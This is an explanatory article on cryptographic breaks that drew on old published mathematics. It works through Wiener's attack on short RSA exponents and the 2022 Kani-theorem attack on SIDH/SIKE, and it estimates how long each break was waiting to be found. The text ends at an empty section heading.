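# Old mathematics behind sudden cryptographic breaks, and whether AI systems can find more of it

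## What does it mean for a break to have been waiting in the literature?

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over a channel that anyone can tap. Web traffic, email, remote logins and card payments depend on it. A break is an attack that defeats such a system, or cuts its security well below what its designers claimed. Some breaks needed new mathematics, but others used results that had been in print for years before anybody saw that they applied. In 2022, for example, an attack built on a theorem from 1997 broke SIKE, a system meant to withstand quantum computers.

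### Public keys, hard problems and the cost of an attack

In older ciphers the sender and the receiver share one secret key, so one must get the key to the other before they can exchange private messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed giving each user two keys instead, a public one that anybody can use to encrypt and a private one that only its owner can use to decrypt. They had no practical system for doing this. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977) supplied one in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, and it became known as RSA, after their initials.

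An RSA user picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get the modulus N. The user also needs two exponents, e and d, whose product leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), written φ(N). The public key is N and e, and the private key is d. To encrypt a message, written as a number M smaller than N, the sender raises M to the power e and takes the remainder after dividing by N. The key's owner raises that remainder to the power d and divides by N again, which leaves M as the remainder. In an example from Rivest and colleagues, p = 47 and q = 59 give N = 2773, with e = 17 and d = 157. The message block 920 encrypts to 948, which decrypts back to 920.

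Anyone who can split N into p and q can compute φ(N), and from it d. Factoring is therefore RSA's hard problem, the mathematical task believed infeasible on which the system's security rests. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers must be slow, and *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem* (Boneh, 1999) still listed as an open question whether an attacker has to factor N to read the messages.

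Cryptographers measure an attack by the number of elementary operations it takes, usually written as a power of two. Using the fastest factoring method they knew of, Rivest and colleagues estimated that factoring a 100-digit N would take 2.3 × 10^15 operations, or about 2^51, and a 200-digit N 1.2 × 10^23, or about 2^77. At one microsecond per operation, the first would take 74 years and the second 3.8 billion years. Such estimates are based on the best attack known to the person making them. A better method immediately lowers them for every key already in use.

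The inventors of RSA wrote that no technique could prove an encryption scheme secure, so the only test was whether anyone could think of a way to break it, and they urged readers to try. But when a system survives these attempts, an observer cannot tell whether its underlying problem is hard or whether the attackers did not know the theorem that would have let them break it.

### Overhang, age and waiting time

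The latent insight overhang is the set of published results that would break a system or solve a problem if someone made the connection. It includes only public knowledge. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a system equivalent to RSA in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997, so it was not part of the overhang during those years. Agencies may also hold unpublished attacks that outsiders cannot count.

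A break from old material needs four things:

- a mathematical result that bears on the system's hard problem;
- a practical algorithm for using that result at realistic key sizes, since a theorem showing that public data determine the secret is no help if the calculation takes 2^100 operations;
- a target, meaning a system that its designers have described in enough detail to attack;
- someone who knows enough about both the result and the target to connect them.

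A break is waiting when the result, the algorithm and the target are all in print and nobody has connected them.

To put years on this, call an ingredient any published theorem, algorithm or technique without which the attack would not work. An ingredient's age is the number of years from its publication to its use in the attack. The waiting time belongs to the break as a whole. It is the number of years during which the target and every ingredient were public and nobody had published the attack:

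waiting time = date of the attack − latest date among the target and the ingredients

A theorem's age is more striking than the waiting time, but it overstates neglect. Suppose a theorem from 1800 breaks a system published last year. The theorem is more than two centuries old, but the break has been waiting for a year at most, because before that there was nothing to attack. If the theorem became usable only through an algorithm discovered after the system was published, the wait starts with the algorithm. This is why the order of events matters so much for the knapsack system, an early rival of RSA.

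### Wiener's attack on short private exponents

RSA decryption time is roughly proportional to the number of bits in the private exponent d, so a short d is tempting. Wiener (1989), in *Cryptanalysis of Short RSA Secret Exponents*, gives the example of a smart card that communicates with a larger computer. The card has little computing power, and a short d would spare it most of the work. Boneh puts the speedup at a factor of ten or more for a 1024-bit modulus. But Wiener showed that anyone can recover such an exponent from the public key.

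His attack starts from the fact that the product of the two exponents, ed, leaves remainder 1 when divided by φ(N), so ed = kφ(N) + 1 for some whole number k. Dividing both sides by dφ(N) shows that e/φ(N) and k/d differ by only 1/(dφ(N)). The attacker does not know φ(N), but N is a good substitute, because φ(N) = N − (p + q) + 1 and p and q are each only about as large as the square root of N. The fraction e/N, which anyone can compute, is therefore very close to k/d, whose denominator d is the secret exponent.

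An attacker can use continued fractions to find k/d from e/N. A continued fraction writes a number as a whole number plus 1 over (a whole number plus 1 over (a whole number, and so on)). Cutting the expression off after each step gives a sequence of ordinary fractions, called convergents, which approximate the number unusually well for the size of their denominators. The attack relies on a result Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1798. If a fraction a/b in lowest terms lies within 1/(2b²) of a number x, then a/b is one of the convergents of x. When d is short enough, k/d meets that condition for x = e/N, so the attacker only has to list the convergents of e/N and test each one.

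Take N = 90581 and e = 17993. Dividing 90581 by 17993 gives 5 with remainder 616, and dividing 17993 by 616 gives 29 with remainder 129, so the expansion begins

17993/90581 = 1/(5 + 1/(29 + …)).

The opening convergent is 0, which is useless. The next is 1/5, which suggests k = 1 and d = 5. If that guess is right, then φ(N) = (5 × 17993 − 1)/1 = 89964, and p + q must be 90581 − 89964 + 1 = 618. Two numbers with sum 618 and product 90581 are the roots of x² − 618x + 90581 = 0, and solving it gives 239 and 379. Both are whole numbers and their product is N, so the guess was right, and the attacker now has the private exponent and the factors too. (Wiener's own toy key, with N = 8927 and e = 2621, gives way on the third guess.)

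Boneh proves that the attack always works when e < φ(N), q < p < 2q and

d < (1/3)N^(1/4).

The proof is short. With p and q in that range, N and φ(N) differ by less than 3√N, so e/N is within 3k/(d√N) of k/d. Because e is smaller than φ(N), k is smaller than d, so 3k is less than N^(1/4) and the gap is less than 1/(dN^(1/4)). That is below 1/(2d²), as Legendre's condition requires. In the example, the bound on d is about 5.78, so d = 5 barely qualifies. For a 1024-bit modulus, Wiener calculated that the method finds private exponents up to about 2^255. It requires testing on the order of a thousand convergents, whereas trying 2^255 candidates one by one is infeasible.

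Wiener's attack does not break ordinary RSA. As he pointed out, it fails when d is about as long as N, and *Breaking RSA with Diophantine Approximation* (Yang, 2026) still describes RSA as secure when used carefully. The attack only breaks RSA that has been made faster by choosing a short d. Wiener also gave a repair for this case. Adding a multiple of φ(N) to e until e exceeds N^1.5 defeats the attack however short d is, but it slows encryption.

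### Putting dates on it

In 1989, Legendre's theorem was 191 years old and RSA had been public for 12 years, so the waiting time by the formula is 12 years. The other 179 years came before RSA was public, so they are not evidence about anyone's diligence.

Even the figure of 12 years depends on which dates one picks. MIT issued the RSA paper as a technical memo in April 1977, *Scientific American* brought it to a wide public that August, and the journal version followed in February 1978. Wiener's manuscript is dated 3 August 1989, and the abstract in the EUROCRYPT '89 proceedings, Wiener (1990), *Cryptanalysis of Short RSA Secret Exponents*, refers readers to a full journal paper of May 1990. The wait is therefore between eleven and a half and thirteen years. Most cases of this kind probably have a similar uncertainty, so differences of a year or so between breaks should be ignored.

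A larger doubt is what counts as the target. Rivest and colleagues told users to pick a large random d, but the danger they named was that an attacker might find d by direct search. A 40-digit d next to a 200-digit N would have been safe from direct search, with some 10^40 candidates to try, but Wiener's attack would still have found it. The wait was 12 years if the target is RSA with any private exponent too long to search for, but shorter if the target is the specific proposal to speed up decryption with a short d, because the wait then starts when that proposal appeared. *Tunable balancing of RSA* describes the proposal only as an early one, so 12 years is best read as an upper limit.

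A paper's citations are a poor guide to which ingredients its attack needed. Wiener does not cite Legendre. For continued fractions he cites Donald Knuth's 1969 textbook on algorithms, and he works out his own condition for success case by case over several pages. Later accounts, including Boneh's, get the same conclusion in a line or two from the classical theorem, which *Continued fractions and RSA with small secret exponent* credits to Legendre by name. Wiener managed without the 1798 theorem, so it was not strictly necessary, but the attack does need some guarantee that k/d will appear among the candidates, and mathematicians had had one since 1798. It seems more sensible to date the ingredient by what the attack needs than by what its author happened to have read. This choice makes the ingredient 191 years old (Legendre) rather than 20 (Knuth), but it does not change the waiting time,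 because both dates fall before RSA.

The choice of what to count as an ingredient matters little in Wiener's case, but it changes the waiting time when an ingredient is younger than the target. Ten years after Wiener's attack, Boneh and Durfee's *Cryptanalysis of RSA with Private Key d Less than N^0.292* (1999) raised the limit on breakable exponents from N^0.25 to N^0.292. *Practical attacks on small private exponent RSA* (Li, Zheng and Qi, 2023) still gives this as the best theoretical bound. The 1999 attack builds on a method for finding small solutions to polynomial equations modulo N, which Don Coppersmith published in full in 1997 and which relies on a lattice-reduction algorithm from 1982. The waiting time is two years if Coppersmith's method counts as an ingredient, but seventeen if it counts as part of the work of making the connection and only the 1982 algorithm is an ingredient.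 The shorter figure looks closer to the truth, since Coppersmith's method was a substantial discovery in its own right, but a reader could reasonably disagree, so a waiting time means little unless the ingredients are listed with it.

Even with carefully assigned dates, a list of known breaks is biased because it leaves out connections that nobody has made yet. Some of the longest waits may be among those still running. Known breaks can therefore show that an overhang existed, but not how much of it is left.

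How many of the known breaks had been waiting in this sense, and for how long? Do AI systems, which can read far more of the literature than any one cryptographer, shorten the wait?

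## How did a 1997 theorem about abelian surfaces break SIKE?

On 5 July 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning systems that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. On 30 July Castryck and Decru, two mathematicians at KU Leuven, posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) and a program that recovered SIKE private keys on a single processor core. Their attack relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 in a pure geometry paper, *The number of curves of genus two with elliptic differentials*.

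SIKE is built on SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman), a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. A key exchange lets two people agree on a secret number using only a public channel. The attack breaks SIDH, and therefore also breaks SIKE.

### Elliptic curves, torsion points and isogenies

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 6x² + x, plus one extra point written 0. The line through two points P and Q meets the curve at a third point, and flipping the sign of that point's y-coordinate gives P + Q. This addition follows the familiar rules, with the extra point as zero, and 2P means P + P, 3P means P + P + P, and so on. In cryptography the coordinates come from a finite field, a finite set of numbers with its own addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. SIKE uses a field of p² numbers a + bi, where p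 is a large prime, a and b are remainders after division by p, and i² = −1.

An N-torsion point is a point T with NT = 0. For the values of N that SIKE uses, a curve has N² of these points, and they form an N-by-N grid that wraps around at the edges. Two suitable points P and Q form a basis, which means that each N-torsion point is xP + yQ for exactly one pair of whole numbers x and y between 0 and N − 1.

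An isogeny is a map φ from one elliptic curve to another that is given by ratios of polynomials and respects addition, meaning that φ(P + Q) = φ(P) + φ(Q). If P and Q are the two basis points, then φ(xP + yQ) = xφ(P) + yφ(Q), so φ(P) and φ(Q) determine φ on the whole grid.

The points that φ sends to 0 form a subgroup called the kernel, and for the isogenies in SIDH, the degree is the number of points in the kernel. The kernel also determines the isogeny, because given a finite subgroup G of a curve E, standard formulas produce an isogeny with kernel G and the equation of the curve where it ends, the quotient E/G. Degrees multiply when one isogeny follows another, so an isogeny of degree 3^137 amounts to a walk of 137 steps, each of degree 3. Someone who knows the route can compute the walk quickly, but someone who knows only the starting and ending curves has to choose among three onward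 directions at nearly every curve.

Every isogeny φ of degree d has a return isogeny φ̂ of the same degree, from the second curve to the first. Applying φ and then φ̂ multiplies each point by d.

### The SIDH key exchange

SIDH's public parameters include a prime p = 2^a·3^b − 1, where 2^a and 3^b are about the same size, and a starting curve E. They also include a basis P, Q of the 2^a-torsion of E and a basis R, S of its 3^b-torsion. SIKEp434, the smallest of SIKE's four parameter sets, has a = 216 and b = 137, so p is a 434-bit number.

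1. Alice picks a secret number s below 2^a. She computes the isogeny α whose kernel consists of the multiples of P + sQ. It is a walk of a steps of degree 2, and it ends at a curve A.
2. Bob picks a secret number t below 3^b. He computes the isogeny β whose kernel consists of the multiples of R + tS, a walk of b steps of degree 3 that ends at a curve B.
3. Alice sends Bob the curve A and the two points α(R) and α(S). Bob sends Alice the curve B and the two points β(P) and β(Q).
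4. Alice computes β(P) + sβ(Q) and takes the isogeny from B whose kernel consists of that point's multiples. Bob computes α(R) + tα(S) and does the same from A. Both arrive at the same curve, and a number that they compute from its equation is their shared secret.

Bob publishes the two extra points in step 3 because Alice has to repeat her walk from his curve, B, but her directions are points on E. Since β respects addition, β(P) + sβ(Q) equals β(P + sQ), so she can use the two points to compute the image of her kernel on B without learning β.

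An eavesdropper can also use β(P) and β(Q) to work out β on every 2^a-torsion point, and SIKEp434 has 2^432 of them. SIDH's hard problem is to find β from E, B and these values. Cryptographers had always been uneasy that this differs from finding an isogeny between two curves with no further information. Still, the best general attacks before July 2022 did not use the extra points. They searched for a path from both ends, which *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) estimates would take about p^(1/4) operations on an ordinary computer and p^(1/6) on a quantum one. For SIKEp434 that is roughly 2^108 and 2^72.

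### Kani's criterion

The product C × B of two elliptic curves C and B consists of the pairs (X, Y) with X on C and Y on B. It is an abelian surface, the two-dimensional analogue of an elliptic curve. Most abelian surfaces are Jacobians rather than products, meaning that they are constructed from a single curve y² = f(x), where f has degree 5 or 6.

Surfaces have isogenies and quotients too. A one-to-one map ι that respects addition and matches the N-torsion points of C with those of B defines a subgroup G of C × B, made up of all pairs (X, ι(X)). If ι inverts the Weil pairing, a function that assigns an N-th root of 1 to any two N-torsion points, then the quotient (C × B)/G is again an abelian surface of the kind considered here. It is either a Jacobian or a product of two elliptic curves, and if it is a product, it is said to split.

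By Kani's criterion, the quotient splits exactly when ι comes from an isogeny diamond of order N. Such a diamond is an isogeny from C to B whose kernel is the sum of two subgroups that meet only in 0 and have sizes c and d, with c + d = N. The isogeny has degree cd and factors in two ways, depending on which subgroup is divided out first, so there are four curves at the corners of a diamond. One route goes from C to E by an isogeny g of degree c, then to B by an isogeny β of degree d. The other goes from C to F by an isogeny β′ of degree d, then to B by an isogeny g′ of degree c.

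The reason the degrees add is visible in a short calculation, which Maino, Martindale and colleagues, in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, write with matrices. Define a map Φ from C × B to E × F by

Φ(X, Y) = (g(X) − β̂(Y), β′(X) + ĝ′(Y)).

The corresponding map back takes (U, V) to (ĝ(U) + β̂′(V), g′(V) − β(U)). Applying Φ and then this map gives ĝ(g(X)) + β̂′(β′(X)) = cX + dX in the first coordinate, since the terms in Y cancel because the two routes round the diamond agree. The second coordinate works out the same way. The round trip therefore multiplies every pair (X, Y) by c + d = N, so Φ is an isogeny of the required kind, and it ends at the product E × F.

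So a diamond always gives a product. The other half of the theorem is the converse, that if the quotient splits, it comes from some diamond of order N.

### Testing a guess about Bob's path

Bob published the values of β on the 2^a-torsion, so the attacker sets N = 2^a. The attacker uses β, which has degree 3^b, as one side of a diamond, so the other side needs degree c = 2^a − 3^b. Suppose the attacker can find an isogeny γ of degree c from E to a curve C. Its return isogeny g goes from C to E, and β goes from E to B. The degrees of g and β add up to 2^a, so Kani's criterion applies to C × B.

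The attacker can write down the subgroup without knowing β. The pairs (γ(P), β(P)) and (γ(Q), β(Q)) generate it, up to a harmless sign. The attacker computes the first point in each pair and reads the second from Bob's public key.

This quotient always splits for a genuine public key, so testing the key alone tells the attacker nothing about Bob's walk. The attacker instead guesses the first few steps of the walk, say k steps that lead from E to a curve E₁. If the guess is right, an isogeny of degree 3^(b−k) leads from E₁ to B and carries the images of P and Q on E₁ to the points Bob published; otherwise, no such isogeny exists. The attacker runs the test from E₁ instead of E, with c = 2^a − 3^(b−k). The quotient splits for the right guess and, with overwhelming probability, for no other. The attacker keeps the right guess, extends it by another step or two, and repeats the test until the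 whole walk is known.

(For SIKEp434, 3^137 is in fact slightly larger than 2^216, so c is positive only after at least one guessed step. The attacker can also lower the power of two by doubling the published points, which gives more values of c to choose from.)

To compute the quotient, the attacker splits the isogeny into a chain of *a* steps, each a (2,2)-isogeny, whose kernel has four points. The first step glues C and B into a Jacobian, using formulas that Everett Howe, Franck Leprévost and Bjorn Poonen published in 2000. The next *a* − 2 steps are Richelot isogenies, which map one Jacobian to another by classical formulas. At each of these steps, the polynomial f(x) factors into three quadratics, whose coefficients form a three-by-three determinant. Before the last step, the attacker computes this determinant again. If it is zero, the chain ends at a product and the guess was right.

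A wrong guess also gives a valid subgroup and a valid chain of isogenies, but the chain ends at a different surface, which is almost never a product. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, a lecture given two days after the paper appeared, explains why by counting surfaces. The curves in SIDH are all supersingular, a special family with about p/12 members, and a chain that starts from two of them stays within a corresponding family of surfaces. About p²/288 of those surfaces are products, one for each pair of supersingular curves, and about p³/2880 are Jacobians. If a wrong guess leads to an effectively random surface, that surface is a product with probability about 10/p, or 2^−430 for SIKEp434. Nobody had proved that wrong guesses behave randomly, but the program worked, and at that probability a false positive is not a practical concern.

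### The auxiliary isogeny and a toy example

The remaining requirement is γ, the isogeny of degree c. Computing an isogeny whose degree has a large prime factor is slow, and c usually has one. SIKE's starting curve makes it possible to avoid this slow computation.

The curve y² = x³ + x has a map to itself that sends (x, y) to (−x, iy). Applying it twice gives (x, −y), which is −(x, y), so the map behaves like a square root of −1. SIKE's starting curve E, y² = x³ + 6x² + x, is one step of degree 2 away from that curve and inherits twice this map, written 2i, which has degree 4. For any whole numbers u and v, not both zero, the map that sends X to uX + v·(2i)(X) is an isogeny from E to itself. Its degree is u² + 4v², the squared length of the complex number u + 2vi. If c has the form u² + 4v², the attacker can therefore construct γ with almost no work. This shortcut isn't available on E₁,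 the curve at the end of a guess, but the guess itself gives the attacker a path from E₁ back to E, which can be used to carry γ over.

c has this form if all its prime factors leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Sutherland puts the chance of this at about 1/√a, or one in fifteen for SIKEp434. The attacker varies the number of guessed steps and the power of two until they find a suitable c. Finding u and v requires factoring c, but c depends only on the public parameters, so the same factorisation works for every key. Castryck and Decru included a table of u and v values with their program.

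A toy version with a = 5 and b = 3 shows how the numbers fit together. Here p = 2^5·3^3 − 1 = 863, which is prime. Bob's secret t lies between 0 and 26, and his walk has three steps and degree 27. Then

2^5 = 3^3 + 5 and 5 = 1² + 4·1²,

so u = v = 1, and the map that sends X to X + (2i)(X) has degree 5. The diamond has sides 5 and 27, which add up to 32. The pairs (γ(P), β(P)) and (γ(Q), β(Q)) generate a subgroup with 32² = 1,024 elements, and after five (2,2)-isogenies the quotient of E × B by that subgroup is again a product of two elliptic curves.

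Finding t takes guesses. One guessed step leaves a path of degree 9, but 32 − 9 = 23 and 16 − 9 = 7 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, so neither has the form u² + 4v². Two guessed steps leave degree 3, and 32 − 3 = 29 = 5² + 4·1². Bob's first two steps can go nine ways, and the attacker tests each of them. The right one splits. Three continuations are then left for the last step, and the attacker checks which of them reaches B with the right points. That is at most 12 trials instead of 27. (With p this small, the 10/p estimate gives each wrong guess about a 1 percent chance of splitting by accident, so the toy attack could misfire.)

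The saving looks modest here because the walk is short. Each extra step in Bob's walk triples the number of possible keys but adds only a few tests. SIKEp434 has 3^137, or about 2^217, possible values of t. By Sutherland's count, the basic attack needs about 9b/4 chains of (2,2)-isogenies, or roughly 300 for b = 137.

### How fast it runs

Sutherland ended his lecture by running the program on $IKEp217, a reduced-size challenge for which Microsoft had offered 50,000 US dollars. The program took less than five minutes on one core. The table compares the original timings Sutherland reported with those Castryck and Decru gave in a conference talk in April 2023.

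| Parameters | 2^a and 3^b | NIST security level | July 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 | 2^110, 3^67 | none | under 5 minutes | 85 seconds |
| SIKEp434 | 2^216, 3^137 | 1 | under 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2^250, 3^159 | 2 | about 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 2^305, 3^192 | 3 | about 8 hours | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 2^372, 3^239 | 5 | about 20 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

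Going from SIKEp434 to SIKEp751 increases the old search from about 2^108 to about 2^188 operations, but it made the new attack only about twenty times slower. Larger parameters could not have saved SIKE, because keys big enough to resist this attack would have been far too big to use.

Others soon made the attack faster. Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, described a version for SageMath, a free computer-algebra system, nine days after the original paper appeared. Oudompheng and Pope (2022), in *A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath*, gave the explicit formulas that made it fast. Decru and Kunzweiler (2023) used chains of (3,3)-isogenies to recover Alice's secret instead of Bob's, which took 11 seconds for SIKEp751, the largest parameter set.

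The original attack needed only mathematics that was older than SIDH. In 2022, Kani's theorem was 25 years old, the gluing formulas were 22, and the Richelot formulas were far older. The waiting time is therefore the eleven years between SIDH's publication in 2011 and the attack.

### Recovering the key without guessing

The attack of July 2022 relied on two unproven assumptions, that wrong guesses behave randomly and that a suitable c can always be found nearby. It also relied on SIKE's starting curve, which has a convenient map 2i and which the designers could have changed. In 2021 Craig Costello, one of the designers, had suggested moving to a random starting curve if attacks on the published points ever worked against SIKE's parameters.

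Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted their own attack on 8 August 2022 and corrected an error in its matrix on 25 August. They had found the attack mostly independently, although Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project. They later combined it with work by Benjamin Wesolowski and code by Lorenz Panny and Giacomo Pope in the joint paper.

Their method replaces the guessing with a direct calculation. Putting X = 0 into the formula for Φ gives

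Φ(0, Y) = (−β̂(Y), ĝ′(Y)).

The first coordinate is, up to sign, the return isogeny β̂ of Bob's secret isogeny β. The attacker does not know β̂ but can compute Φ, because the kernel of Φ comes from public points. Applying Φ to 3^b-torsion points Y of Bob's curve gives the points β̂(Y), which generate the kernel of β, the private key. In favourable cases this requires only one two-dimensional isogeny, whereas Castryck and Decru needed at least one for every base-3 digit of the secret. Because no wrong guesses arise, the attack does not need the assumption about how they behave.

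Wesolowski's part removes the other assumption for any curve whose endomorphism ring is known. This ring consists of all isogenies from the curve to itself, such as multiplication by a whole number or the map 2i. An attacker who knows the ring can construct an isogeny of any required degree, whether or not c has the form u² + 4v². Maino and colleagues prove that the attack then runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. The proof assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that most number theorists believe.

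A random starting curve was still a possible repair, though an awkward one. As Castryck and Decru pointed out, every known way of generating such a curve in public also reveals a path back to the old one. A trusted party would have had to generate the curve and destroy the record of how, or Alice would have had to take a secret random walk before each exchange. With such a curve, the attacker would have no shortcut to γ and would have to look for a value of c with only small prime factors. For $IKEp217, Maino and colleagues found one whose largest prime factor is 321,193, but using it takes up to 3^7 = 2,187 guesses. Luca De Feo, who had co-invented SIDH, showed them a search that makes the whole attack subexponential, which is much faster than the old path search but slower than polynomial time. Maino and colleagues ran their program only on toy primes of 34 and 64 bits. On this evidence,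 a random starting curve would have left SIDH weaker, though perhaps usable with longer keys.

### Zarhin's trick and the attack in dimension eight

Damien Robert of the French research institute Inria ruled out that possibility three days later, on 11 August 2022, by posting a polynomial-time attack for any starting curve. In *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time*, he proves that the attack works without relying on the Riemann hypothesis or any assumption about random behaviour.

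If the attacker knows nothing special about a curve, the only available isogenies from the curve to itself are multiplications by whole numbers. Multiplication by n has degree n², and c is rarely a perfect square, so these can rarely serve as γ. On two copies of the curve, the map that sends (X, Y) to (uX − vY, vX + uY) still uses only multiplication by whole numbers, but composing it with its dual multiplies each point by u² + v². This map can therefore replace γ whenever c is a sum of two squares.

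With four copies it always works, because every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. In the toy example the attacker could do nothing with c = 23 on the single curve. But 23 = 3² + 3² + 2² + 1², and from these four numbers one can build the array

```
3  -3  -2  -1
3   3   1  -2
2  -1   3   3
1   2  -3   3
```

The squares in each column add up to 23, and any two different columns multiplied entry by entry add up to 0. Use the rows as the coefficients of a map on four copies of E, so that the top row sends (X, Y, Z, W) to 3X − 3Y − 2Z − W. Applying this map, and then the map whose matrix has the rows and columns swapped, multiplies every point by 23. The pattern is the multiplication table of the quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. Yuri Zarhin used this pattern in 1974 to prove a structural result about abelian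 varieties, the analogues of elliptic curves in any dimension, and mathematicians call the technique Zarhin's trick.

Robert applies Bob's isogeny to four copies of E, which gives four copies of B. The diamond calculation is nearly the same, but it now describes an isogeny from the eight-dimensional product of four copies of E and four copies of B to itself. β is again one of its entries. The attacker no longer has to factor c, because a fast randomised method writes any positive whole number as a sum of four squares. For SIDH's small step sizes, the attack's running time grows about as slowly with key length as that of the key exchange itself.

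But the constant factor is much larger. One standard way of writing down a point in dimension eight takes 2^16 = 65,536 coordinates, and a more compact one takes 256. Robert therefore also described an attack in dimension four, which uses sums of two squares and needs an assumption about how soon suitable parameters can be found. Dartois (2024) implemented the four-dimensional version in *Fast computation of 2-isogenies*. The implementation recovers keys for all of SIKE's parameter sets within a few seconds on a laptop, even when the endomorphism ring of the starting curve is unknown, so Costello's fallback would not have saved SIKE.

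### Which systems the attack reaches

All these attacks require the degree of the secret isogeny and its values at enough torsion points. Two other proposals that publish such values, B-SIDH and Séta, were broken along with SIDH. CSIDH, CSI-FiSh and SQISign also rely on isogenies, but the attacks do not apply to them because they do not publish a secret isogeny's values at points. Robert stresses that, as far as anyone knows, finding an isogeny between two given supersingular curves is still exponentially hard in general, even for a quantum computer.

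Cryptographers have since used Kani's construction in new systems. It lets them describe an isogeny of very large degree compactly, by its values at a few points, and still compute with it. The digital signature scheme SQIsignHD depends on this, and Dartois wrote his code both for that scheme and for attacking SIDH.

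## Why did nobody use Kani's theorem against SIKE for eleven years?

Castryck's lecture *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022) traces the attack on SIKE to an idea Decru had around 2020 for building a new cryptographic tool from isogenies. The tool did not work, but Decru thought the same approach might help break SIDH, and he took it to Castryck, one of his former doctoral advisers. While searching the literature, they came across Kani's 1997 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Castryck found the theorem "almost immediately applicable to SIDH", and they then worked out the attack in one or two days.

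Kani's theorem had been in print for fourteen years when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, and another eleven passed before anyone used it to attack SIDH. Perhaps cryptographers did not know the theorem, or knew the mathematics of surfaces but did not expect it to reveal anything about curves. Or perhaps too few people were trying to break SIDH.

### Abelian surfaces in cryptography before 2022

Besides Kani's theorem, the attack needs Richelot isogenies and the formulas for gluing two elliptic curves into a Jacobian. Friedrich Richelot published his formulas in 1837 in Crelle's Journal, which also published Kani's theorem in 1997. Howe, Leprévost and Poonen circulated the gluing formulas in 1998 and published them in a journal in 2000. Sutherland recommended Benjamin Smith's 2005 doctoral thesis to his audience as background on Richelot isogenies.

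Cryptographers were using some of this well before the attack. In 2018 Craig Costello, one of SIKE's designers, was looking for a faster way to run SIDH. His paper *Computing Supersingular Isogenies on Kummer Surfaces* shows how to carry out Alice's walk as a chain of Richelot isogenies between surfaces. A year later Castryck, Decru and Smith published *Hash Functions from Superspecial Genus-2 Curves Using Richelot Isogenies*. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and theirs treats the message as directions for a walk from one Jacobian to the next. Such a walk is very unlikely to land on a product of two elliptic curves. In their 2022 attack on SIKE, Castryck and Decru looked for such a landing as the sign of a correct guess.

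Other researchers were working on related problems. Maino and colleagues cite Yan Bo Ti's 2019 thesis on isogenies of abelian varieties in cryptography, and a preprint by Sabrina Kunzweiler on computing long chains of (2,2)-isogenies efficiently. Kunzweiler's preprint was posted between 30 July and 8 August 2022, judging by its place in the Cryptology ePrint Archive, so she almost certainly didn't start it in response to the attack.

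### Warnings about the published points

An earlier isogeny system did without the extra points. In 1997, the year of Kani's theorem, Jean-Marc Couveignes proposed a key exchange that used isogenies between ordinary elliptic curves, where two walks lead to the same curve in either order. Reviewers rejected his paper, which circulated among a few experts until Rostovtsev and Stolbunov rediscovered the idea in 2006. In 2010 Childs, Jao and Soukharev found a quantum attack on this system, and Jao and De Feo responded with SIDH. SIDH needs the extra points because it uses supersingular curves, where the walks cannot simply be swapped.

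In 2016 Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti showed that if Alice reused her key, a dishonest Bob could send her slightly altered points, watch whether the exchange still worked, and learn her secret bit by bit. SIKE had a check that caught altered points, so it could still offer long-term keys.

Christophe Petit's attack of 2017 worked against honest users too. It starts with a map θ from the starting curve E to itself, such as SIKE's 2i. The attacker considers what happens on going back from Bob's curve to E along the secret isogeny β, applying θ, and returning along β. Adding multiplication by a whole number n gives

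τ = βθβ̂ + n,

which is a map from Bob's curve to itself. The attacker cannot yet compute τ everywhere, but Bob's published points show what it does to the 2^a-torsion. If the degree of τ is 2^a times a small number, this is enough to reconstruct τ, and then β.

But the degree of τ is at least the square of β's degree. For SIKEp434 that square is about 2^434, and the published torsion accounts for only 2^216, so the attacker would have to search for a remaining factor of at least 2^218. Petit's method therefore worked only on unbalanced variants of SIDH, where the published torsion is far larger than the degree of the secret isogeny. Kani's diamond adds the degrees, so 2^a only has to exceed the degree of β itself, and SIKE's parameters meet that condition after the attacker guesses a step or two.

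Kutas, Martindale and colleagues extended Petit's idea in *Weak instances of SIDH variants under improved torsion-point attacks* (2020). An expanded 2021 version, with Victoria de Quehen as first author, came with a program that broke a six-party variant of SIDH. With six parties, each secret isogeny uses about a sixth of the available digits and the published points cover the other five-sixths, so the exchange is badly unbalanced. De Quehen and colleagues stressed that their results revealed no weakness in SIKE.

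*How to not break SIDH* (Martindale and Panny, 2019) came close to listing the parts of the eventual attack. It collects natural-looking approaches that fail, to save newcomers time. Some tackle the plain problem of finding a path between two curves. One of these is Weil restriction, which turns a curve into a surface by splitting each coordinate a + bi into the remainders a and b. Other approaches try to exploit the extra points, for example by interpolation, which would reconstruct β from its known values. But β, written as a ratio of polynomials, has a degree of about 3^137, so nobody could even store the coefficients.

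The 2022 attack is a kind of interpolation that uses a surface made from two curves instead of a single curve. Martindale and Panny had considered both surfaces and the extra points, but they listed them under different problems.

### The case for SIKE

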